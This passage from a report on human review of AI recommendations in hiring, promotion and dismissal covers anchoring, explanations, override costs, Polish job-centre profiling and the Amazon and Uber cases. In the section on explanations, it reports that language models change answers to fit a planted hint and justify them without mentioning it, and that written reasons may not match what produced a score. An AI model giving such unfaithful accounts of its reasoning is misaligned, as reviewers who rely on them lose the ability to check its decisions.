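The report included a link to the video and full transcript, but recruiters mostly did not use it. They had gained a new source of evidence about the candidate, but they relied on the AI's summary of it without checking it against the original. An employer that includes the original record in the file should therefore check whether reviewers open it.

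### When an AI gathers the evidence and a person decides

An AI can also collect evidence without recommending anything. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied this at a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same guide as the recruiters, who were expected to ask about matters such as gaps in employment. A human recruiter made every decision, using the transcript, the audio recording and the results of a standardised language and analytical test.

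Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. A 2026 version of the paper adds that the people hired were no less productive. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study.

Recruiters rated the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own but gave them less weight. At the walk-in sites, a one-standard-deviation rise in the interview score was associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of an offer after a human interview, but only a 7-point higher chance after an AI interview. Recruiters gave more weight to the language test instead. This seems a sensible response to second-hand evidence, though the study cannot show whether it led to better choices.

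Decisions also took longer after AI interviews. Among remote applicants who went on to start the job, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days, compared with 2.6 days after a human interview. Most of this time was presumably spent waiting for review, since the typical AI interview lasted less than ten minutes.

The experiment is good evidence that software can gather useful information for a human decision, but it does not show that recruiters can catch a bad recommendation, because the AI made none.

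### What explanations do

Vendors often supply an explanation along with a score. A local explanation gives the reasons for one recommendation, such as the factors that lowered an applicant's score. A global explanation describes how the model works in general. Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed 37 studies of AI assistance and found conflicting results for both kinds of explanation. In some studies, people who saw evidence against the recommendation felt better informed and considered the recommendation for longer, while another found that such evidence only added to the mental effort. One study found that a model card, which summarises a model's training data, known biases and intended use, reduced automation bias, but others found that model cards made no difference.

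Ziadeh and Knoche also found that subject experts rely less on local explanations, because they can judge the raw data themselves, and care more about how the model works overall. An experienced recruiter might therefore get more from one page about the tool's weaknesses than from a list of reasons beside every score.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) shows how easily people can overlook an error that an explanation has made visible. In its experiment, online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested replacements and gave reasons for them. In a quarter of cases, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Participants could have noticed this by comparing the list with the photograph.

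When the AI was wrong in this way, people who saw its advice and explanation picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who answered the same questions without AI. No group received the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show that the explanation itself did any harm. But Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply having an explanation increased trust, and they suspect that people take an explanation as a sign of general competence instead of checking what it says. This does not always happen, since the professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues saw a grade for every characteristic and still mostly ignored the AI.

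An explanation is most useful when a reviewer can check it. Given "Fourteen months without work since 2021, minus 14 points", a reviewer can check the dates on the CV and ask whether the gap should count against the candidate. A reviewer given only "Limited career momentum" would not know what to check or question.

Language models make this problem worse because they write vague reasons so well. For the payroll applicant, a model might write that she "has sound technical skills but limited recent exposure to senior stakeholders". A busy reviewer could accept this as a considered judgement, although she lost the interview because of the gap. One model may calculate the score and another write the reasons afterwards. Even when a single model does both, its reasons may not match what produced the score. When researchers add a hint to a test question, language models often change their answer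 to fit it and then justify the new answer without mentioning the hint.

Little research has examined how an AI's reasons for its recommendations affect reviewers. Ziadeh and Knoche found no study of whether a conversational AI should explain the actions it recommends. The nearest evidence from hiring concerns the accuracy of CVs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites experiments by Takano in which human checkpoints and restrictions in the AI's instructions each reduced unsupported content in CVs, though neither removed every subtle error.

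An employer can test a written explanation by changing one fact in a copy of the file and running the software again. If removing the career gap raises the score from 68 to 82, and the explanation mentioned only senior stakeholders, the explanation left out what mattered most. The test takes a few minutes per file, so it suits spot checks and disputed cases better than routine review.

### Before or after the score

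An obvious remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers form a provisional view before they see the score. Three experiments besides Swaroop and colleagues' have tested this, and they suggest that it helps somewhat but has a drawback.

*Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020) tested whether it matters when people see an automated ranking of job applicants. In each of five rounds, 122 participants, mostly students, listened to short recordings of six new applicants and chose one. Some saw the ranking before listening, some after making a first choice, and some not at all. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose or how long they took. In the first round, those who saw the ranking after a first choice averaged 466 seconds, against 442 for those who saw it before listening. By the last round, both groups took less than 300 seconds.

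Participants who judged first were more satisfied with their decisions and gained more confidence in their ability to select staff. They had good reason for both, because the ranking was always right and confirmed their first choice 84% of the time. But a faulty ranking that matched a recruiter's prejudices would presumably also have increased their satisfaction and confidence. Because the ranking contained no errors, the experiment also cannot show whether judging first helps people catch them.

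In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues used an AI that did make mistakes. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results straight away, and they agreed with 71% of the findings it flagged. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis first, and they agreed with 65%. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so recording a diagnosis first did not measurably increase the average time, although individual radiologists varied widely.

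The effect on accuracy went in both directions. For the findings on which experts are least likely to disagree, the results were:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's results first | 96% correct | 62% correct |
| Judged first | 94% correct | 66% correct |

Judging first raised reviewers' accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. At those rates, it would reduce total mistakes only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. The differences were small and the groups tiny, so that threshold is imprecise. But where an employer's software is fairly accurate, reviewers who judge first may catch more of its errors while also overriding more of its correct recommendations.

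The radiologists who judged first also revised only 5% of the diagnoses that differed from the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues point to earlier research showing that people find it hard to reverse their own decisions. A recruiter who has recorded "reject" may likewise stick to that decision when a correct AI score contradicts it.

Buçinca and colleagues tried three ways of making people think. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. When the AI was wrong, people in these groups found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately and 49% for people who had no AI. The three methods did about equally well. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, they made no significant difference to accuracy.

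Participants tended to give worse ratings to the designs that protected them best from the AI's mistakes, so reviewers may well press their employer to remove those designs. A 30-second wait on each of 2,000 applications would also add almost 17 hours, unless reviewers used the wait to read the file.

An employer that wants reviewers to judge before seeing the score must also hide less obvious signs of it. If the software sorts applications from best to worst, a recruiter who opens number 1,400 can probably guess the recommendation. The software would have to show the files in random order, without colours, until the reviewer had recorded a view. If reviewers don't have time to judge every case this way, it makes most sense to do so for cases near the cut-off and decisions that could lead to someone losing their job.

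### What vendors keep to themselves

Vendors can keep several of these items secret, which prevents employers from giving them to reviewers. Micro1, for example, treats the instructions it gives its AI and the way it combines skill ratings as trade secrets. Aka and colleagues could describe the system's inputs and outputs but had no access to its inner workings, and a recruiter at an ordinary customer is unlikely to learn more than they did.

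Software that employers use to build their own models has similar gaps. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, tested eight such tools on HR data. Most reported final fairness figures without showing what caused a bias, and few had charts comparing the model's performance across groups.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply some of the missing information. They must design each system to be transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply clear and complete instructions. The table compares the items a reviewer needs with what those instructions must contain, according to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act.

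| Item in the reviewer's file | What Article 13 requires in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Original application or work record | Nothing; the employer already holds it |
| Inputs the system used | Specifications for input data, "when appropriate" |
| Criteria and weights | Not named; information to help interpret the output, "where applicable" |
| Error rates and limits | Expected accuracy and known circumstances that affect it; performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" |
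| Cut-off score | Not named |
| Candidates ranked below | Nothing |
| Evidence the system never saw | Nothing |

The accuracy requirement is the firmest, and Article 15 repeats it. But an accuracy figure is useful only if the reviewer knows what the vendor counted as a correct answer. A tool that predicts which applicants past recruiters would have chosen could be 95% accurate while reproducing those recruiters' dislike of career gaps.

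It is less certain whether the payroll applicant's reviewer would learn about the deduction. One could argue that nobody can properly interpret a score of 68 without knowing that each month out of work lowers it by a point, but a vendor might reply that a general description of "career history" is enough. The instructions also go to the employer, and Article 13 does not require anyone to show them to the reviewer. An employer would do better to settle both points before buying, by writing the disclosures it needs into the contract and summarizing them on a page that reviewers can keep beside the file.

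### Nobody hears about the good candidate who was turned away

Some information does not exist, such as how rejected applicants would have done in the job. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 6,319 applications led to an offer. The company could find out which of those applicants started work and whether they stayed, but it could learn nothing comparable about the other 60,000 or so applicants.

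Reviewers get lopsided feedback. Colleagues will notice if a recruiter overrules a rejection and the new employee does badly, but nobody finds out if the recruiter approves the rejection of someone who would have been excellent. Over the years, a conscientious recruiter could conclude that the software's rejections are nearly always right without having seen any evidence either way. Vendors have the same problem when they measure accuracy, unless they have outcomes for people the software would have rejected.

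Whether rejected candidates find jobs elsewhere is weak evidence of whether the AI judged them correctly. Aka and colleagues checked LinkedIn profiles after five months and found that 21% of candidates who had failed the AI interview reported a new job, against 23% of those who had passed. The researchers' interpretation is that finding a job also depends on how hard someone is looking, so the similar rates may not mean that the AI's verdict hardly mattered.

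A better method is to interview a few randomly chosen candidates whom the software rejected, without telling the interviewer which ones they are. Suppose the software recommends rejecting 1,000 people and the employer interviews 30 of them anyway, which takes 15 hours. If three prove suitable, the best estimate is that the software recommended rejecting about 100 suitable applicants. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 270, but repeating this for each vacancy would narrow the range. The employer could then add the result to the error rates in the reviewer's file.

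## What makes a reviewer free to say no?

Suppose the reviewer reads in the payroll applicant's covering letter that she spent those 14 months in treatment for cancer, and concludes that the software was wrong to recommend rejecting her. The override button works, but the reviewer may still approve the rejection because an override would mean writing a report, missing the day's target and explaining the decision to a manager who wanted a shorter list.

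Reviewers have formal power when the employer's policy allows them to override a recommendation and the software has a button for it. To have practical power, they must also be able to override without suffering negative consequences. Nearly all the laws described earlier cover only formal power, although the Platform Work Directive also protects reviewers from dismissal and discipline for overriding.

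### What an override costs

Some systems let a reviewer approve a recommendation with one click but require written reasons for an override. Suppose that each file takes three minutes to read and each justification takes ten minutes to write. The careful reviewer from the first example, who overrides 12 of 100 recommendations, needs seven hours for the 100 files. A colleague who reads them just as closely but approves everything needs five. If the employer expects 20 files an hour, the colleague meets the target and the careful reviewer manages about 14, so a manager who looks only at the totals will think the careful reviewer is slow.

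An employer that asks reviewers to justify their decisions only when they disagree with the software makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. The employer may have good reasons for wanting the justifications, such as catching prejudiced overrides or finding out where the software goes wrong.

Colleagues can also make it harder for a reviewer to say no. A hiring manager who wants the post filled by Friday will not welcome a reviewer who reopens 30 rejections. In a disciplinary case, a supervisor may already want the worker gone, so a reviewer who overrides the software's misconduct flag also contradicts the supervisor. Contradicting a manager is harder for someone of low rank, who may also struggle to get evidence, since a warehouse manager can leave an HR assistant's email unanswered for a week.

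Then there is blame. Imagine a reviewer who thinks there is a 70% chance that the software has wrongly rejected an applicant. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the employer, the reviewer should override. But a mistaken override tends to come to light and a mistaken rejection seldom does, as explained earlier, so a reviewer who cares only about their own record will approve the rejection. (Dismissals are somewhat different, because a wrongly dismissed worker can complain. Even then, the reviewer can reply that they followed the system.)

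### Professionals who put the company first

A reviewer may also hold back from saying no without being threatened. After their experiment with HR and banking professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues invited 13 volunteers from the group to one-hour interviews and two-hour workshops, in which the volunteers worked through some of the choices again while thinking aloud.

The volunteers could tell their own prejudices apart from those of their employer and of society. But they saw their role as representing their employer's point of view, and they expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the employer's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the employer first. They deferred much less to the AI. They were happy for it to analyse data, but they thought themselves better at judging an individual case and doubted that it could rate an interview.

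This loyalty is not obviously a fault, because an employer pays HR staff to apply its policies, and their private views are not always fairer than the policy. In the experiment, 60% of the professionals said they preferred German applicants. But loyalty does make a reviewer a weak safeguard against a bias that serves the company's goals or that the company has written into its criteria. If the employer has decided that career gaps should count against people, a loyal reviewer will let the payroll applicant's 68 points stand.

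The volunteers also asked for more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override, and EU Policy Lab also concluded that professionals need clearer guidelines. Guidance can help a reviewer justify an override. If the company's written policy says that gaps due to illness do not count, a reviewer who overrides the score is following that policy. The thirteen volunteers' accounts reveal this motive, but they are far too few to show how common it is. The volunteers were also describing their work to researchers, which may have made them sound more or less principled than they are.

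### Why Polish job centres almost never changed a score

The best-documented case of reviewers not using their power to override a tool comes from Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019. The tool sorted unemployed people rather than job applicants, and it applied a fixed scoring rule, but its reviewers were in much the same position as a recruiter who is shown a candidate's fit score.

The software placed each person in one of three "profiles" according to their supposed employment potential. It used 24 items. Eight, such as age, sex and disability, came from existing records, and most of the rest came from an interview with a counsellor. It put about a third of people in the lowest profile, which shut them out of most forms of help. They had no right of appeal, but the counsellor could change the result.

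Counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. (AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a less precise figure, just under 1%.) The counsellors knew the option existed, since 49.3% had used it at least once.

The people using this software did not think it was accurate, although a low override rate can mean that. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch describes, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022) also found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. Automation bias depends on trusting the software, so it is a poor explanation for their reluctance.

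Counsellors had several reasons not to change a profile. They had to type a justification for each change, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, which the ministry could check. They also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

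The system's reputation for objectivity probably mattered too, though not because counsellors believed in it. Policy-makers had promoted the score as "objective" and contrasted it with the "subjective" assessments of frontline staff. Anyone who changed a profile had to justify in writing why they had overridden a score officially considered more objective than their own judgement.

Counsellors could also disagree less openly. They decided which preset answer matched what the unemployed person had said, and the person could not see the list. Homelessness, for example, was not among the 22 obstacles to finding work. Some counsellors ticked the closest option, such as "too much competition", while another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person was given the lowest profile regardless of the scoring. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) adds that some clerks adjusted the profile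 to suit the person's expectations. None of this required a justification. By making open disagreement burdensome, the ministry had encouraged hidden disagreement, which no one could check and which could hurt the unemployed person as easily as help them. A recruiter who dislikes writing override reports might similarly alter an input until the system produces the score they want.

In discussing the Polish case, *How context matters* (2025) identifies four kinds of influence on whether staff can oversee a system: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. Earlier research had concentrated instead on the mental limits that make people rely too much on automation.

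Counsellors' overrides played no part in ending the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, whose *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* drew on statistics from 100 job centres, campaigned against it and forced the ministry to publish the scoring rules. The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled on a more formal point, that parliament, not the government, should have defined which data the tool could use. The government abolished the profiling in June 2019, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*. Counsellors had left 99.4% of the results unchanged, which an official who looked only at the logs would have mistaken for agreement.

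### The moral crumple zone

The Polish clerks worried about being blamed for changing a result. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a more general problem, in which a person takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they protect the system and the people behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

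Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but the control room gave them no direct reading of the water level, and the plant's managers had put up with a clogged pipe for weeks instead of shutting down the reactor. Elish objects to an account of the accident that considers only the operators.

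These operators were blamed for overriding an automatic system, and a worker could easily conclude that leaving the machine alone is safer. People also get blamed for failing to step in. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges.

A reviewer in an HR department could face either accusation. An employer accused of discriminatory rejections might blame the recruiter who approved 400 of them in a day, without mentioning that it had set the quota and never disclosed the weights. But the reviewer's behaviour depends less on whether there is blame than on which decisions attract it. If wrong approvals were as likely to cause trouble as wrong overrides, fear of blame might make a reviewer more careful. When only overrides leave a record, as in the Polish job centres,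 that fear makes a reviewer timid.

Elish picked well-known accidents to illustrate an idea, so her cases cannot show how often this happens. Green (2022) reaches a related conclusion from government policy. He argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms let agencies and vendors escape responsibility for harm the algorithms cause. He would put the burden on people with the power to change the system. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain democratic approval.

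### Does accountability make people check?

Blaming a powerless reviewer may be unfair and yet still make reviewers check more. Psychologists have tested this mainly with flight simulators.

People often follow a machine's advice even when there is no penalty for ignoring it. In one experiment in Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, students flew a simplified simulator with an automated aid. They knew that the aid made mistakes and that their other instruments never did. The aid gave six instructions that conflicted with those instruments, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none. Nobody would have punished these students for ignoring the aid, so practical power alone does not make people catch errors.

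In an early study, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again found that this kind of accountability reduced errors in a further experiment, published in 2000. In a thesis, Wilkins cites that experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that little of the research on accountability has involved automation.

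The effect was weaker among professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested experienced pilots in airline-style cockpits in *Automation Bias*, telling the pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel responsible, rather than because feeling responsible makes people careful.

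Later results are also mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, except among students who were accountable for their performance. In the one experiment on hiring, Kupfer and colleagues told students that they would have to answer questions about their reasons, and found that this had no significant effect.

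Accountability can also make judgement worse. Hall (2015) reviews research in which accountability amplified some biases and reduced others, and links it to age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations. These mixed results make sense because people who must answer to someone try to work out what that person wants. The simulator experiments rewarded accuracy, and the instruments showed which answer was accurate. A Polish counsellor answered to a ministry that had already called the score objective, so agreeing with the score was the safest way to satisfy the ministry.

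So the experiments give some support for holding reviewers accountable for whether they were right, and none for holding them accountable only for disagreeing with the AI. None of the experiments compared the two directly. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), a registered experiment, is testing how accountability for an AI's errors affects people's reliance on its advice, but it is due to run until December 2027.

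### Making it cheaper to disagree

Employers and lawmakers have several ways to increase a reviewer's practical power. The evidence for them is thin.

| Remedy | Cost it reduces | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | Dismissal, discipline, poor appraisals | Polish staff feared their supervisors; no test of whether protection changes decisions |
| Reasons for approvals too | Extra work and scrutiny for overrides | Indirect and mixed, from the accountability experiments |
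| Reviewer outside the line of management | Pressure from a manager who wants the result | No direct test; loyalty to the company would remain |
| Escalation to someone senior | Having to contradict a superior alone | No direct test |
| Written guidance on overrides | Uncertainty, and the appearance of disloyalty | Professionals ask for it; no test of its effect |
| Union or works-council agreement | Any of these, depending on its terms | No test of its effect on decisions |

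**Protection from retaliation** works best against open punishment, because it is much harder to prove that a mediocre appraisal or a dull assignment was a response to too many overrides. Speed targets also commonly penalize reviewers for the time they spend on overrides. An employer can remove this penalty without any legal protection by leaving that time out of the target.

**Asking for reasons whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation** has the most experimental support, though that support is limited. If every decision needed a one-minute note, 100 files would take an extra 100 minutes, but a careful reviewer would no longer fall behind a colleague who approves everything. A quicker version would require a ten-minute justification, whatever the decision, for five files in 100, picked at random before anyone opens them. This would add 50 minutes. Reviewers may paste in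 "does not meet criteria" every time, but asking them to name one fact in the file that the software did not use would make that harder.

Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides to detect biased ones. This need not make reviewers afraid to disagree with the AI if the employer looks for patterns across many files and examines approvals in the same way.

**A reviewer from outside the line of management** does not depend on the warehouse manager for a promotion. But that reviewer is also further from the work, so they may not know that moving bins leaves no scans, and will need more time to find out. An outside firm is more independent still, but if it charges by the file, it can earn more by hurrying.

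**Escalation** lets a junior reviewer say "I'm not sure" instead of "no". If the careful reviewer passed on 12 files in 100 and a senior colleague spent 15 minutes on each, the colleague would need three hours. Escalation works only if the senior colleague actually examines each file. If nearly every file comes back with the software's recommendation confirmed, the junior reviewer will stop sending them, and the employer will have two people signing decisions that neither has really reviewed. The Amsterdam judges took roughly this view of Uber's two-person rule.

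A collective agreement can set terms that a reviewer could not negotiate alone, such as a maximum number of files per day, time for phone calls, or a ban on ranking reviewers by how often they override the AI. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, a say over technical systems that monitor staff behaviour or performance, and over guidelines for selecting people for hiring, transfer and dismissal. A council can use this to bargain over how review works. It has less reason to protect outside applicants, who are not yet employees and cannot vote in council elections.

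Such an agreement may also have to settle how the employer can use the logs that show whether reviewers catch errors. These logs also monitor the reviewers, so a works council may want to restrict them. One compromise would be to let the employer use the logs to judge the review process as a whole, and to look at an individual's record only after repeated failures on seeded cases. Reviewers could then override the software without worrying about each decision, and the employer could still identify a reviewer who approves everything.

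## How does review work in promotion, discipline and dismissal?

Most of the evidence so far comes from hiring, where reviewers work through large numbers of files about strangers. A reviewer who checks a recommendation to promote, discipline or dismiss a worker has fewer cases and a longer record of each person, and may have known the worker for years. The worker can also respond to the recommendation. A good review should therefore be much easier, but in the best-known cases employers have struggled to show that anyone used these advantages.

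### Fewer cases, more evidence

Suppose that software in a warehouse with 1,000 workers flags 20 of them a week for low productivity. At an hour each, the flags take a reviewer 20 hours. An hour for each of the 2,000 job applicants in the earlier example would have taken one person more than a year. The employer can afford the hour here, and has good reason to spend it, since a wrong dismissal costs the worker an income and may cost the employer a lawsuit. The hour might go like this:

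| Step | Minutes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read the scan log | 10 | Another worker's scans, or a break counted twice |
| Read the personnel file and earlier warnings | 15 | Whether a bad week is unusual for this person |
| Ask the supervisor | 10 | Work that leaves no scans |
| Hear the worker | 20 | Illness, a broken scanner, an agreed absence |
| Write down the reasons | 5 | Gaps in the reviewer's own argument |

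The longer record can mislead the reviewer. If six automatic warnings before a dismissal all come from the same faulty scanner, they seem to agree but are only one piece of evidence repeated six times. The reviewer needs to check some of the original events, especially if a supervisor spent only two minutes on each warning. Old appraisals have a similar weakness if the manager saw the software's score before writing them. In experiments with public managers and employees, Bellé, Cantarelli and Belardinelli (2017) found that people rated the same performance more highly after seeing a higher earlier score.

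Hearing the worker is often the quickest way to find out what the software missed, provided that the employer asks about something specific within a few days. A worker may be able to explain "You made no scans between 14:10 and 14:57 on 3 March", but "Your productivity was low in March" gives them almost nothing to respond to. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, so that drivers lost bonuses. A driver could have pointed to the incident, and a reviewer could have watched the footage in less than a minute.

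A supervisor who knows the worker can save time, because they may remember, for example, who was training new staff on a given afternoon. But they may also like or dislike the worker, or have set the target that the worker missed. This hardly matters for a minor warning, but for a dismissal it seems better for the supervisor to supply the facts and someone else to decide.

### Promotion

Ratings usually reach managers on a dashboard. The Assembly committee's analysis describes Centrical, which ranks workers using data on tasks, accuracy, training and sales, and WorkTime, which uses computer activity to rank office staff by productivity and distraction. An engineer who spends her afternoons helping colleagues at their desks will score badly on computer activity, even though a company choosing a team leader should want to know about that help.

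A worker who receives a warning knows there is a decision to object to, but an employee whom the software never suggests for a senior post may not learn that the company considered anyone for it. The reviewer therefore needs a list of everyone eligible, not just the suggested names, with the reasons for leaving people out. Spending an hour on each of eight plausible candidates for a post would take a working day, which is not much time for a decision that may last ten years.

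There is little reliable evidence on how often software influences promotions. The OECD's survey of managers, described at the beginning, covered tools that reward good work, but the reward may be a bonus or a better shift rather than a promotion. The survey gives better evidence on whether managers feel able to review the tools' output. More than a quarter said they could not easily follow a tool's logic, and a similar share were concerned that nobody was clearly accountable if a tool led to a wrong decision.

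CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which reproduces the legislature's analyses, reports that the California Federation of Labor Unions relied on a much more dramatic figure. In a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and layoffs, and 20% of those managers let AI make final decisions without human input. A manager who once asked a chatbot about a pay rise could have answered yes. The survey suggests that some managers delegate these decisions, but it is poor evidence of how many do.

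No published field study seems to measure how often managers follow an AI's promotion ratings or how many incorrect ratings they catch. The closest substitutes are experiments on hiring, but these leave out the manager's own knowledge of the candidates, which could make a manager harder to mislead or more confident in a prejudice.

There is better evidence on ratings of potential made by people. In *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2022), Benson, Li and Shue studied nearly 30,000 management-track employees of a large North American retailer. Women received higher performance ratings than men but lower potential ratings, which accounted for 30% to 50% of the gap in promotion rates. Women later outperformed men who had the same potential rating, so the ratings had underestimated them.

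No software was involved, but a company might well train software on ratings like these, and the software would then tend to give women lower scores for potential. A reviewer who checked those scores against managers' past ratings would find that they matched, and might take this as confirmation. Later performance is a better check, and employers can use it more easily for promotion than for hiring, because an employee who misses a promotion usually stays. The employer can see how she does the following year, though only in her old job. If people with low potential scores keep outperforming people with high ones, reviewers should give the scores little weight.

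### Amazon's warehouse dismissals

Discipline has produced more documented cases than promotion, because workers who lose their jobs complain. In April 2019, The Verge reported on a letter that Amazon's lawyer sent to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices. A former worker at a Baltimore warehouse had alleged that Amazon dismissed him for activity protected by labour law. The lawyer replied that Amazon had dismissed him for missing his productivity target, as it had hundreds of others at the same site. Amazon put the number dismissed for this reason at roughly 300 full-time workers between August 2017 and September 2018.

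According to the letter, Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate and automatically generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could override the process, and denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone.

Both accounts could be true. A supervisor may be able to cancel termination notices and still have no part in most of them. If a notice takes effect unless someone steps in, the supervisor's silence counts as approval, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the supervisor agreed with the notice or never opened it. Judging Amazon's reply would require knowing how many notices supervisors cancelled and whether anyone had to examine a notice before the worker lost the job.

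Amazon was also answering different accusations in the two statements. It helped Amazon to show that supervisors had no influence when the claim was that a supervisor held a grudge, and that they had some when the claim was that machines were firing people. An employer may describe its review differently depending on the accusation, which is a good reason to ask for records made at the time.

### What the Amsterdam judges found missing

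Two members of Uber's risk team had to agree before a driver permanently lost an account. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal nevertheless decided that Uber had made solely automated decisions about drivers from Britain and Portugal, whom it had accused of fraud. One driver had allegedly used software to manipulate the app. Uber had not told the drivers exactly what they were accused of doing.

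The court was not convinced that the reviewers played much more than a symbolic role. Uber had not shown that anyone spoke to the drivers before closing their accounts, or explained what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. The rule that two people must agree did not make up for this. Two reviewers whose only evidence is the same fraud signal can easily make the same mistake.

The judges ruled on the drivers' rights under data protection law, including Article 22 of the GDPR, and did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. Uber lost partly because of what it failed to prove, so its reviewers may have been more careful than its evidence showed. An employer can avoid both careless review and missing evidence by having the reviewer call the driver, ask about the disputed trips and record the answers. That might add 20 minutes to each case.

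Uber also argued that a full explanation would help fraudsters avoid detection. This is a reasonable concern, and an employer need not publish the threshold that triggers a flag. A driver can respond to a list of suspicious trips without knowing how the software found them. The court ordered Uber to explain its decisions, and later that year another Dutch court ordered it to pay EUR 584,000 for not complying fully.

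The appeal court decided a case against Ola, another ride-hailing firm, on the same day. Ola's software gave each driver a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, and made deductions from drivers' pay. The drivers wanted to know how these worked, and the court ordered Ola to explain. Ola had not used the scores to close anyone's account, but they could affect how it treated drivers and what work it gave them. Eight months later, the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scores in the SCHUFA judgment.

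The Ola case matters to reviewers because a low score may harm a worker before any decision reaches them. Suppose a firm sends a driver fewer trips for three months because of his fraud score, then considers dismissing him for low earnings. A reviewer who checks only the earnings will find that they are low. To find out why, the reviewer would have to ask how the firm had allocated trips.

### A failed face check

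Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxford, lost access to the Uber Eats app in 2021 after the company said the selfies he took to log in did not match the photo on his account. He asked for a person to check them. He brought a race discrimination claim with support from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and a drivers' union, and Uber settled it with a payment in 2024. By then he had returned to work as a courier.

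When the case settled, Uber said that its identity check included "robust human review" and that automated face verification was not the reason Manjang temporarily lost access. Because the parties settled, no tribunal ruled on whether the technology discriminated or examined what a reviewer had seen.

This should have been one of the easier recommendations to review. Comparing two photographs takes a minute and, unlike judging whether someone will make a good manager, requires no prediction. Manjang could also have shown his identity documents on a video call. If he was who he said he was, then either nobody looked properly or somebody looked and got it wrong, perhaps because the software had already flagged a mismatch. An employer that uses face checks should have the reviewer compare the photographs before seeing the software's result, which adds little time.

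### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California legislators heard about the Uber Eats settlement while considering SB 947, a bill on discipline and dismissal by software. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, along with three other laws on AI at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027.

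The law grew out of a broader bill, SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers and job applicants that they used automated systems. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought it a mistake to stop employers from relying mainly on customer ratings, which can help them reward good staff. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, then introduced SB 947, which does not cover job applicants or require advance notices.

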